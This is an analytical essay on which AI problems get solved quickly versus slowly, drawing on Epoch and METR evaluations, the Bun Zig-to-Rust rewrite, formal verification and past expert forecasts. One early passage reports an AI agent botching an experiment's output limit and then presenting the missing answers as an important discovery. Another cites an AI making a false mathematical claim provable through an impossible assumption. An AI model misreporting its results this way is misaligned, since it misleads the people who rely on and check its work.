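Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't put the models 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the requirements they met were often the easier ones. For example, they could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning one into a workable experiment. If a person had submitted the same work, every task would have been sent back for revision or rejected outright.

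Hong and colleagues describe one failure of judgement in a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra had to test other models. Astra set the limit on the length of their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these missing answers as an important discovery about what the models could do. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

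In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led its general index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the standard for employees, so even the two with the highest benchmark scores still couldn't do Epoch's work unaided.

Epoch's test is small, and it gave models only one attempt at each task, so it can't measure how often they would succeed on repeated attempts. The standard is also stricter than it sounds, because human employees revise their drafts after comments from colleagues and the models got none. Giving both a round of feedback might be fairer, but the test would then measure how well a model works with people rather than alone.

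The result shows why an agent can score fairly high and still automate very little work. If a draft has to meet 20 equally hard requirements, an agent must meet each one about 97% of the time to produce an acceptable draft half the time. Most of the improvement in usefulness therefore comes as the success rate on each requirement approaches 100%. The same pattern in multi-step tasks made language models' abilities seem to emerge suddenly.

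Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The success rate may be below 90%, but that is enough for this task because anyone can see within seconds whether to ask for another chart. A flawed experiment takes much longer to spot, so Epoch would need a far more reliable agent before delegating experiments in the same way.

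### Can agents catch their own mistakes?

People finish long projects despite frequent mistakes because they notice and correct most of them. If agents do the same, their errors needn't compound, and multiplying the success rates of single steps underestimates their chance of finishing a task.

Correcting their own errors could make agents much more reliable. An agent that makes an error in 1% of its steps, and never fixes one, completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. If it notices and fixes 90% of its errors, only one step in 1,000 goes permanently wrong, the same as if it had made a tenth as many errors, and it completes the task 90% of the time. Fixing 99% has the same effect as making a hundredth as many errors, and raises the completion rate to 99%.

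Agents can already recover from some tool failures. In the Princeton tests, most models did almost as well when tools failed at random as when they worked properly. If one call in five fails and a task takes ten calls, an agent that gave up at the first failure would complete the task only 11% of the time. The models must therefore have been retrying or finding another way.

METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system in which each repair uncovers new problems, so an agent can hardly finish it without responding to setbacks. If such a task took 1,000 actions, a 50% success rate would allow only one fatal error in about 1,400 actions. Agents probably make many more mistakes than that and fix them along the way.

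But a failed tool call usually returns an error message, and a bug makes a test fail, so the agent gets an outside signal that something is wrong. Astra's experiment for Epoch produced no error message. Answers were missing from more than a fifth of the runs, and the agent drew the wrong conclusion from that evidence.

To correct errors that nothing flags, an agent has to identify which of its results are likely to be wrong. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and reports 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't indicate which tasks it failed. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measured *discrimination*, which is whether an agent is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

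How well an agent's confidence predicts its success determines how many of its failures people can catch. Suppose a firm uses an agent that fails on 20% of its tasks and has enough staff to check one result in five. If the agent is always least confident about its failures, the staff can catch all of them by checking the results with the lowest confidence. If its confidence is unrelated to its success, they catch only a fifth of the failures, and 16% of the firm's results are still wrong.

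## Does the structure of a problem predict how it will be solved?

Epoch AI has partly automated its basic charts but not its experiments, because a bad chart is much easier to spot than a bad experiment. Forecasters would like to use structural differences like this one to predict how whole problems will turn out. To do that, they need definitions strict enough that an optimist and a sceptic about AI would give the same problem the same score.

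### Seven properties to score in advance

Each of these properties should speed up progress, so "yes" is always the hopeful answer.

- *Fixed rules*: someone could write down every permitted move and the test of success before work begins.
- *Fast checker*: during training, a program can mark an attempt within minutes and wrongly accepts fewer than one bad answer in 100.
- *Faithful simulator*: a system that learns in software does about as well on the real task without more training.
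- *Free retries*: a failed attempt costs little more than time, so the user can discard it and try again.
- *Low required reliability*: a system that succeeds 90% of the time, or less, is already useful without supervision.
- *Light tail*: more than half of the failures in a large test are of kinds that the developers have seen before.
- *Cheap data*: enough training examples already exist, or a computer can generate them.

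Developers can't measure performance on rare cases until they have a system to test, but for problems like driving, they had a testable system many years before they had a service.

The table scores ten problems. A problem counts as quick if people could rely on AI for it within about two years of the first system that did it well. The bottom row shows how many of the ten outcomes each property predicts correctly, taking "yes" to mean quick progress and "no" or "partly" to mean the opposite.

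| Problem | Fixed rules | Fast checker | Faithful simulator | Free retries | Low required reliability | Light tail | Cheap data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quick |
| Open problems in mathematics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Quick |
| Protein structure | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Quick |
| Everyday translation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Quick |
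| Casual conversation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Quick |
| Image generation | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Quick |
| City driving | No | No | Partly | No | No | No | No | Slow |
| Household robots | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Not yet |
| Unsupervised office work | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Not yet |
| Designing AI evaluations | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not yet |
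| Outcomes predicted correctly | 6 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 9 | 5 | 10 | |

Some of these scores are debatable. Go gets a light tail because ordinary opponents almost never reach the positions that defeat KataGo. Office work gets "partly" for data because finished documents are plentiful but records of how people produced them are not.

A forecaster who predicted that every problem would be solved quickly would get six right. Predicting from whether a problem has fixed rules does no better, so the rule that closed problems are solved quickly and open ones stall works poorly for these cases. Cheap data, low required reliability and free retries are the best predictors, with nine right each. If "partly" is counted as "yes", free retries drops to seven, while cheap data stays at nine.

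Data determine how often developers can get a system to succeed, whatever reliability the task requires. A task that tolerates frequent failure can therefore still be hard to solve if there is little data to train on. For example, a research group designing AI evaluations (tests of what AI systems can do) would gladly throw away nine poor designs to get one good one, but developers have few expert-judged designs to train a model on.

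Whether a problem has a fast checker correctly predicts only seven outcomes, but it is a better guide to where AI will overtake the best existing methods. The three problems in the table with a fast checker, Go, mathematics and protein structure, are also the only three where AI has clearly overtaken those methods. This match is partly circular, because without an agreed way to score conversations, for example, nobody can show that a system holds better ones than the best human talkers.

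### Open worlds where mistakes are cheap

Translation, conversation and image generation are the clearest exceptions to the idea that open-world problems stall. People can ask for anything, and no program can reliably tell whether a joke is funny or a translated letter has the right tone. Yet Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, about two years after researchers first got good results with them. OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 100 million users within months of its release in November 2022.

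These systems still fail on rare requests, but their users can check the results and discard the failures. Someone who wants a picture of a lighthouse can ask for four and keep one. If each picture has a 50% chance of being acceptable, at least one of the four will be acceptable 94% of the time.

Readers who don't know the original language can't check a translation, but machine translation spread anyway because most mistakes do little harm. A clumsy phrase matters much more on a medicine label than on a restaurant menu, so forecasters should consider how a solution will be used when they score a problem.

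Physics determines how a protein chain folds, but nobody could calculate the shape from physical laws fast enough to be useful. Researchers did have a clear score, from the CASP contest, and a public data bank with about 170,000 known structures. Experimenters had spent decades producing those structures through expensive laboratory work, so DeepMind got the data cheaply. Robot developers have no comparable collection.

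AI works well in breast cancer screening without meeting the standard for working alone. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026, *The Lancet*) reports a Swedish randomized trial of about 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read each scan. In the AI group, the software rated each scan's risk, sent most scans to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and marked suspicious areas for them.

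Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. It therefore missed about a quarter fewer cancers. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Interim results had also shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

Neither group reached one nine of reliability (90%) at detecting cancers. The AI was useful because it improved on an imperfect human service and because a radiologist still read every scan. The trial can't show how the software would perform alone, and hospitals would probably demand much better performance before using it that way.

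### The same models with and without a checker

Translation and driving differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of any one property. METR's tests of AI research come closer to isolating one, because the same models attempt tasks in the same field. A program can mark some of these tasks, while others need an expert's opinion.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizon's doubling time at 3.6 months. At that pace horizons grow tenfold in a year, so under the half-life model each further nine of reliability would take about 12 months instead of 14.

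According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, the new tests include more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than any in the old set. Two of the new tests are judgement tasks. In one, models design AI evaluations, which METR's researchers score. In the other, models rate philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

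METR described last year's models as "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations, and newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Newsroom America also reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI designs useful, which seems inconsistent with any of them being above the bar. Perhaps the best designs were barely acceptable but not worth using. Either way, models have improved a lot at a task that has no automatic checker, but they are still much weaker at it than at programming.

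METR found the same split when it tested individual models. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

In September, METR (2026) used both kinds of test on Claude Opus 5.5. One was a low-budget version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard in the least time. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments with ratings. After testing Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its speedrun result, but thought it probably couldn't fully automate AI research. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summaries of both models' tests before METR approved the final text.

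The contrast between the two kinds of task is good evidence that checkability matters, because differences in money, regulation and model quality can't explain it. But progress on judgement tasks is also harder to measure. Speedrun times show every small gain, while a researcher who sorts designs into useful and useless may see no progress for a year and then a leap. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

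The growth rate on checkable tasks is better supported. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's timings came from unusually fast or slow people. The trend could still be wrong if METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't test.

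A task can be hard even when its results can in principle be checked. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports company figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours. They failed about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. Tests for a large system rarely cover everything it has to do, even though programming is considered a checkable field. Forecasters should therefore score individual tasks rather than whole fields.

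Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, describes one project with both checkable and uncheckable parts. The model built a website covering 35 major works to recreate a famously demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Mollick and other AI models found no major factual errors. But the first version was "accurate and joyless", and the second was a children's game with bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes after it was pointed out, but identified none of them on its own. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame the model's judgement or his own vague instructions.

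### A million lines in eleven days

Work on software that has a good set of tests should be some of the easiest to automate. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner tried this on a large project, using Claude to translate Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Sumner founded Bun, which runs code written in JavaScript, the main language of websites. Bun (2026) disclosed that Anthropic has owned the company since December 2025 and that Sumner used an early version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

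*Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how up to 64 copies of Claude, working at once, translated 535,496 lines of Bun's code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, at a cost of about $165,000. One agent wrote code, two others looked for mistakes and another applied the corrections. Sumner estimated that three developers would have needed about a year. The new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on six platforms before the team adopted it, and nobody had deleted or skipped any tests.

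The job had almost every favourable property in the table. The old program defined what the new one should do, tests could run as often as needed, and a failed attempt harmed nobody. Rust's compiler (the program that turns code into machine instructions) provided a second check by rejecting many memory errors that had affected Bun. About 4% of the new code, roughly 27,000 lines, is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler checks less.

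Releasing the result took much longer. *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026) found that no new stable version had come out by 27 July, 11 weeks after the last one. In 18 days, the number of proposed changes from Bun's automated account awaiting a decision had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* (Piirainen) lists the promised release dates, starting with 7 July. On 17 August the version was still unreleased, and Sumner said "let's say tomorrow".

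Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, argued that the tests couldn't justify much confidence. According to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), he asked why the tests hadn't caught the bugs in the old version if they were thorough enough to validate a million lines that no person had reviewed. Kelley has a stake in the dispute, since Bun was abandoning his language. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), he blames Bun's problems on poor code quality.

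The tests showed only that the new version matched the old one in the situations they covered. The team later found 19 things that the new version did worse, and says it has fixed them all. When a test suite has gaps, some bad code passes, and users then find the gaps.

It's less clear that the translation caused the delay. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was already using the new version by July, and Bun said the coming release would fix more than 3,000 issues, so the team was doing much more than finishing a translation. Even if rare faults caused the whole delay, three months would be much shorter than the stall in driverless cars.

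### Turning part of a problem into a closed one

Developers can change a problem's structure. Waymo chooses its operating domain, and software developers can replace tests with proofs. Unlike a test, which tries particular inputs, a proof covers every input, including those too rare for anyone to think of.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives more detail on how it worked:

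1. The libraries already had *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash.
2. Software automatically converted each fuzz test into a precise statement to prove, that no input up to 64 megabytes causes a crash.
3. Claude wrote a proof for Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The proofs concerned the compiled instructions that a processor carries out, so a mistake by the compiler couldn't invalidate them.
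4. When a bug made the statement false, Claude could repair the program and prove the repaired version.

Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading structured text. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. A program with 18,000 instructions needs about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. The checker can process proofs this long, although nobody would read them.

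Within its stated limits, a proof rules out every failure, including the rare ones that testing can miss. An input of just 20 bytes has about 10^48 possible values, so tests can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Random tests also provide little protection against an attacker, who chooses the input on purpose.

The proofs have important limits. A library that never crashes can still give wrong answers. The proofs cover only single-threaded programs, which do one thing at a time, and only the parts of a library that its fuzz test uses. They also apply to code compiled for RISC-V processors, whereas most computers and phones use other kinds. Claude went further with the Linux operating system's code for the zlib compression format, proving that it matches the published standard. This was possible because the standard already specified exactly what the code should do.

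Few programs have such a standard. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) warn in *The proof is in the spec* that a proof can be valid even if the mathematical model does not match the program or the statement proved does not express what people wanted. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have a reason to stress the need for experts, but their examples are convincing.

In one example, researchers gave an AI system a deliberately false claim, that if 3^*x* = 5 then 3^(*x*+2) = 51, and asked for a formal version. The correct value is 9 × 5, or 45. The system specified that *x* had to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3^*x* equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A proof checker would correctly accept the proof, and a careless reader would then believe the original claim was true.

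Such mistakes are common. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements. Lean could process 89.5% of them, but only 60.5% had the same meaning as the original. In another, leading models wrote descriptions of real software systems with almost perfect syntax, but the descriptions matched the actual code only about 46% of the time.

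Anthropic's project reduced both risks by working on the compiled program and deriving its statements automatically from existing tests. This was possible because "never crashes" is easy to state, whereas nobody can state as exactly what it means to drive considerately past a school. Engineers might prove that a car's braking software always responds to a command within a set time, but recognising a child behind a parked van would remain an open-world problem.

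### Would the table have worked in advance?

Someone who knows how a problem turned out can easily score its structure to match the outcome. In 2015, a developer might have given driving a "yes" for easily collected data, because any car with cameras can record the road, and learned only later how few of those recordings showed anything rare. Scores for required reliability are less prone to hindsight bias, because it was already clear in 2015 that a crash was worse than a mistranslated menu.

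Structure is also little help in predicting when progress will start. Go had fixed rules and a perfect checker throughout the 48 years between the first Go program and AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol. Its structure helps explain why programs improved so fast once developers had the right method and enough computing power, but a forecaster in 1990 couldn't have used it to predict a wait of another quarter of a century.

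Ten hand-picked cases can't support fine distinctions either. A coin toss would get nine or more of the ten right about once in 93 tries, so at least one of seven useless properties would do that well about 7% of the time. That would be fairly reassuring if whoever scored the table hadn't known the outcomes. The three consumer uses of language and images are also so alike that they might count as one case. Merging them leaves eight cases, of which fixed rules correctly predict six, low required reliability seven and cheap data all eight, so the order stays the same but the gap shrinks.

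Differences in money and regulation are a smaller problem. Companies spent many billions of dollars on driverless cars, far more than DeepMind needed for Go, so lack of money can't explain why driving was slower. Regulation is harder to separate from structure, because governments mostly regulate activities in which mistakes hurt people, and those activities also require high reliability.

General-purpose models raise a more serious doubt about predicting from a problem's structure, because they may apply what they learn on checkable tasks to tasks without a checker. The improvement in designing evaluations could be an example, and so could the language models that now lead Playground's robot index. If skills transfer well, a problem's structure will matter less each year.

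The evidence is mixed on whether automatic checks make a field improve faster. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models with such checks. It found no such change on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that models attempt without outside tools, although it had only about a year of early results to compare with. METR, however, found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons at very different levels. If that pattern holds, automatic checks give a field a head start but don't make it improve faster.

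The size of the head start depends on how messy the work is. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared AI's 80% horizon, the longest task it can complete 80% of the time, on benchmarks and in real work. The benchmark horizon was 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. Naam estimated the benchmark horizon from general capability scores, and some of the tasks employees assigned may have been impossible, which would sharply lower the internal horizons. Taken at face value, a 33-fold gap amounts to about 18 months of progress at METR's latest pace. But Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than expected from the benchmark trend, so messy work may be falling further behind.

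## How well have forecasters told the two kinds of problem apart?

The scores in that table were assigned with hindsight, so forecasts dated before the outcomes are a better test of whether anyone could tell in advance which problems would be solved suddenly and which would stall.

### Progress that came early

After Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at Go. By 2014 informed guesses were much shorter. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest Go programs, reluctantly guessed ten years, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom reached about the same figure by extending the programs' recent rate of improvement. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two years later. Extending the trend was sensible, but it didn't account for the possibility of a new kind of program.

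Forecasters made a similar mistake with MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for school students. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from a prediction platform. The best model at the time solved about 7% of the problems, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% in June 2022, roughly three years early. Of the four benchmarks Steinhardt chose, progress fell short of the forecast only on the one that measured worst-case performance, which tested whether image classifiers could withstand deliberately distorted pictures.

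Expert forecasts of programming scores have been too low as well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on a hard coding benchmark to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, which the median expert had expected to take five years. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

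On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure on software tasks by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The record at the time was about five hours. In February, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. Within weeks of making her forecast, Cotra called it much too conservative in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* and guessed that the longest horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

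The 12-hour estimate was still below her range. She revised the forecast because ten months remained and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once. At METR's estimated doubling times, a 12-hour horizon in February would grow to roughly 70–95 hours by the end of December, far above her original range. But METR can't reliably measure horizons that long, so it may never be possible to check the forecast.

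### Promises and bets about driverless cars

Company forecasts for driverless cars were wrong in the other direction.

| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, August 2016 | Driverless cars in a ride-hailing service, in high volume, in 2021 | Argo AI, the developer it backed, closed in 2022 |
| John Zimmer of Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
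| Elon Musk of Tesla, October 2016 | A coast-to-coast drive with no human control by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A large-scale Cruise taxi service in 2019 | Cruise opened to the public in 2022 and lost its permits in 2023 |
| Musk, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla started with 10 to 12 supervised cars in June 2025 |

People who bet their own money did better, though not all of them won. In early 2016 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, bet at even odds that driverless ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. So many people disagreed with him that he made about a dozen similar bets, and he lost. Waymo was in 14 cities by September 2026, so he was about three years too early. The people who bet against him judged driving correctly, so not everyone was too optimistic.

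Some sceptics were too pessimistic. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose any pick-up and drop-off point, even within a restricted area. Waymo has offered something very close to this in San Francisco for years, although anyone who counts remote help as driving could dispute that.

In another bet, made in 2022 and still open, the programmer John Carmack wagered $10,000 against Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the website Stack Overflow, that Level 5 cars would be commercially available in major cities by 1 January 2030. If the deadline were today, Waymo's present service would win Christiano's bet but not Carmack's, because its cars are Level 4.

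### What AI researchers expected

The broadest record comes from surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) asked 352 of them in mid-2016 when AI would reach various milestones. Katja Grace repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared the median dates from the first two surveys with what had happened by 2023. The table below updates some of the outcomes.

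| Milestone | Median date, 2016 survey | Median date, 2022 survey | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026, at least in part |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
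| Beat the best people at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not yet dependably |
| Build any LEGO set | 2026 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |

The largest errors were in mathematics. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on problems from the previous year's Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. The best human score was 90. The 2016 respondents' forecasts were therefore about 26 years too late for the Putnam and up to 40 years too late for theorems. By 2022 researchers had moved both dates decades earlier, but the new dates were still too late.

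In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues added a milestone to their survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. To meet it, an AI given a list of long-standing open problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, must solve one without further human input. The aggregate forecast did not reach even odds of this until after 2047, later than the date by which the researchers gave even odds that machines would do *every* task better and more cheaply than people. OpenAI's October 2026 release, in which a model solved 372 of about 4,000 listed problems, appears to meet the milestone more than 20 years early.

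Researchers don't seem to have expected physical work to be especially slow to automate. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which the median estimate of AI's chance of folding laundry within ten years was 55%, compared with 50% for human-level translation and 55% for winning at StarCraft. Over 20 years, the median was 92% for laundry and 65% for translation. Only 12 to 16 people answered each question.

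Researchers seem to have had only a little success in predicting the order in which AI would reach milestones. In February 2023, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, checked the 2016 forecasts using the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.21. When Rethink Priorities shuffled their dates at random among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31, which suggests that the predicted order contained some information, though this was a single shuffle. For the 2022 survey, Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order respondents expected and the order in which AI reached the milestones.

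Alexander suspects that the 2016 group was partly lucky. In 2022, researchers tended to give tasks that sounded moderately hard the same five or ten years as in 2016. The median forecast date moved back by three years over those six years. The 2022 group also expected AI to master poker in 2027, though it already had in 2019. Nine milestones arrived earlier than the 2022 group's median dates, and none arrived later.

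Rethink Priorities also found that text and code had progressed faster than the 2016 experts expected, and robotics and games more slowly. Most of the game milestones limited how a system could learn, so the result for games is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that closed-rule problems are solved quickly. The Go milestone, for example, allowed a program only about 50,000 practice games, as many as a top player has played. That rules out the millions of games of self-play that enabled programs to beat top players.

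### When does a milestone count as met?

The surveys asked when a task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to, even if none did. Angry Birds has fixed rules, and a program could practise it endlessly, so the absence of a superhuman player by 2023 may reflect a lack of interest more than difficulty. Alexander and Rethink Priorities could count only what laboratories had publicly done, which makes the experts look too optimistic about unpopular tasks.

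Careful judges can disagree about whether a milestone has been met, even when the achievement is public. Alexander counted the history essay milestone as met in 2023. Rethink Priorities decided in February 2023 that it hadn't been met, because the essay had to earn high grades and the group had found no convincing example of one written entirely by ChatGPT that did.

Whether AI has met a milestone can also depend on small details of wording. The full theorem milestone requires AI to prove publishable theorems "routinely and autonomously" and to generate the theorems as well. Most of the famous results of 2026 answered questions that people had posed, so a strict judge could say that AI still hasn't met it. The StarCraft milestone requires a program to beat the best players at least half the time using only video of the screen. Alexander's table describes the laundry milestone as folding "as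 well as the best humans", but the full wording in the later surveys requires folding as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee.

Even the forecast date depends on how researchers ask the question and summarise the answers. Alexander's median for the history essay was 2023, which he judged exactly right. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues averaged each person's full range of probabilities over two versions of the question and got 2026, which would have been three years late. Respondents gave a median of ten years when asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance that AI could write a top-40 song, but they answered 27.5% when asked for the chance within ten years.

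The same happened with the broadest question. The 2016 respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061, but did not give even odds of the same for every *occupation* until 2138. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024. In October 2025, Grace wrote in *FAQ* that its results were still to come and that there was little reason to think such forecasts highly reliable.

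### Karpathy's decade of agents

In October 2025 Karpathy told Patel that this would be the decade of agents, not the year. He meant an agent that was something like an employee or an intern. He used Claude and Codex every day and found them impressive, but he thought they couldn't do an employee's work because they weren't intelligent enough, were poor at operating computers and didn't remember what people told them. He expected fixing all this to take about ten years. He based that figure on intuition, after about 15 years of watching other people's predictions. He had also been too early himself when he worked at OpenAI on an agent that used a keyboard and mouse on web pages, years before language models were good enough to build it on.

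Two months later Karpathy changed his mind about coding. The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English* reports that he thought coding agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December 2025. In a February post, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", though with "a number of asterisks" (reproduced in Willison, 2026).

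Karpathy gave some of the caveats in a talk in April. He posted a transcript in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (2026), and Dubach quotes it at length in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*. Karpathy said he couldn't remember the last time he had corrected an agent, but that agents' code sometimes gave him "a little bit of a heart attack" because it was bloated and brittle. One agent had matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, which fails for anyone who uses two addresses. He thought people still had to decide what to build and take responsibility for the result.

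Karpathy's later remarks and his forecast concern different standards, so the remarks don't refute the forecast. Willison (2025), in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, noted at the time that Karpathy's definition of an agent was more demanding than his own. A coding agent that "basically works" has a programmer to direct it and tests to check it, while an employee often works without either. Epoch's test of models on its own staff's work comes closer to Karpathy's standard, and in November 2026 none of the six models met it.

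Still, the remarks count against his sense of timing. In October he used coding agents as an example of something that didn't yet work, and he didn't expect that to change by Christmas. His forecast is also hard to test, because he never specified what work an agent would have to do or how often it would have to succeed. He would clearly have been wrong if agents could handle most office jobs unsupervised by 2028, but if they still needed a supervisor in 2035, he could say that the decade had been too short.

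### Too late for benchmarks, too early for deployment?

These cases suggest that people underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and overestimate how soon useful products will arrive. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides a better test than famous examples, because its 421 participants gave numerical forecasts before anyone knew which ones would be interesting.

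| Measure, end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

These forecasts mostly don't fit the pattern. Forecasters were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, too high on SWE-bench Verified and too low on the other two. Their largest error was underestimating revenue, the only measure in the table of how much people actually use AI. Half the participants expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, which is unusually bullish. A more typical group would probably have made lower benchmark forecasts, but its revenue forecast might have been lower too.

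Revenue and driverless taxis both involve deployment, but a coding assistant has a programmer to catch its mistakes, while a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel. A narrower pattern therefore fits the evidence better: people are too optimistic about products that must work unsupervised and too pessimistic about those that needn't. This groups revenue with MATH, where people were too pessimistic, and laundry with driving, where they were too optimistic.

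Even the narrower pattern may partly reflect which forecasts people remember. Hut's forecast of a hundred years became famous because it was so wrong. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's forecast for chess fits the pattern less well. In 1958 they predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was 29 years too early, even though chess is as closed a problem as Go.

The driving promises are an even more selective sample. Musk promised a million robotaxis at an investor event, and General Motors was also talking to investors when it promised a service in 2019. Promising an early date helps a company raise money and recruit engineers, so these dates may not have been anyone's honest median forecast. Christiano's losing bets are better evidence of real over-optimism, because he had nothing to gain from naming an early date.

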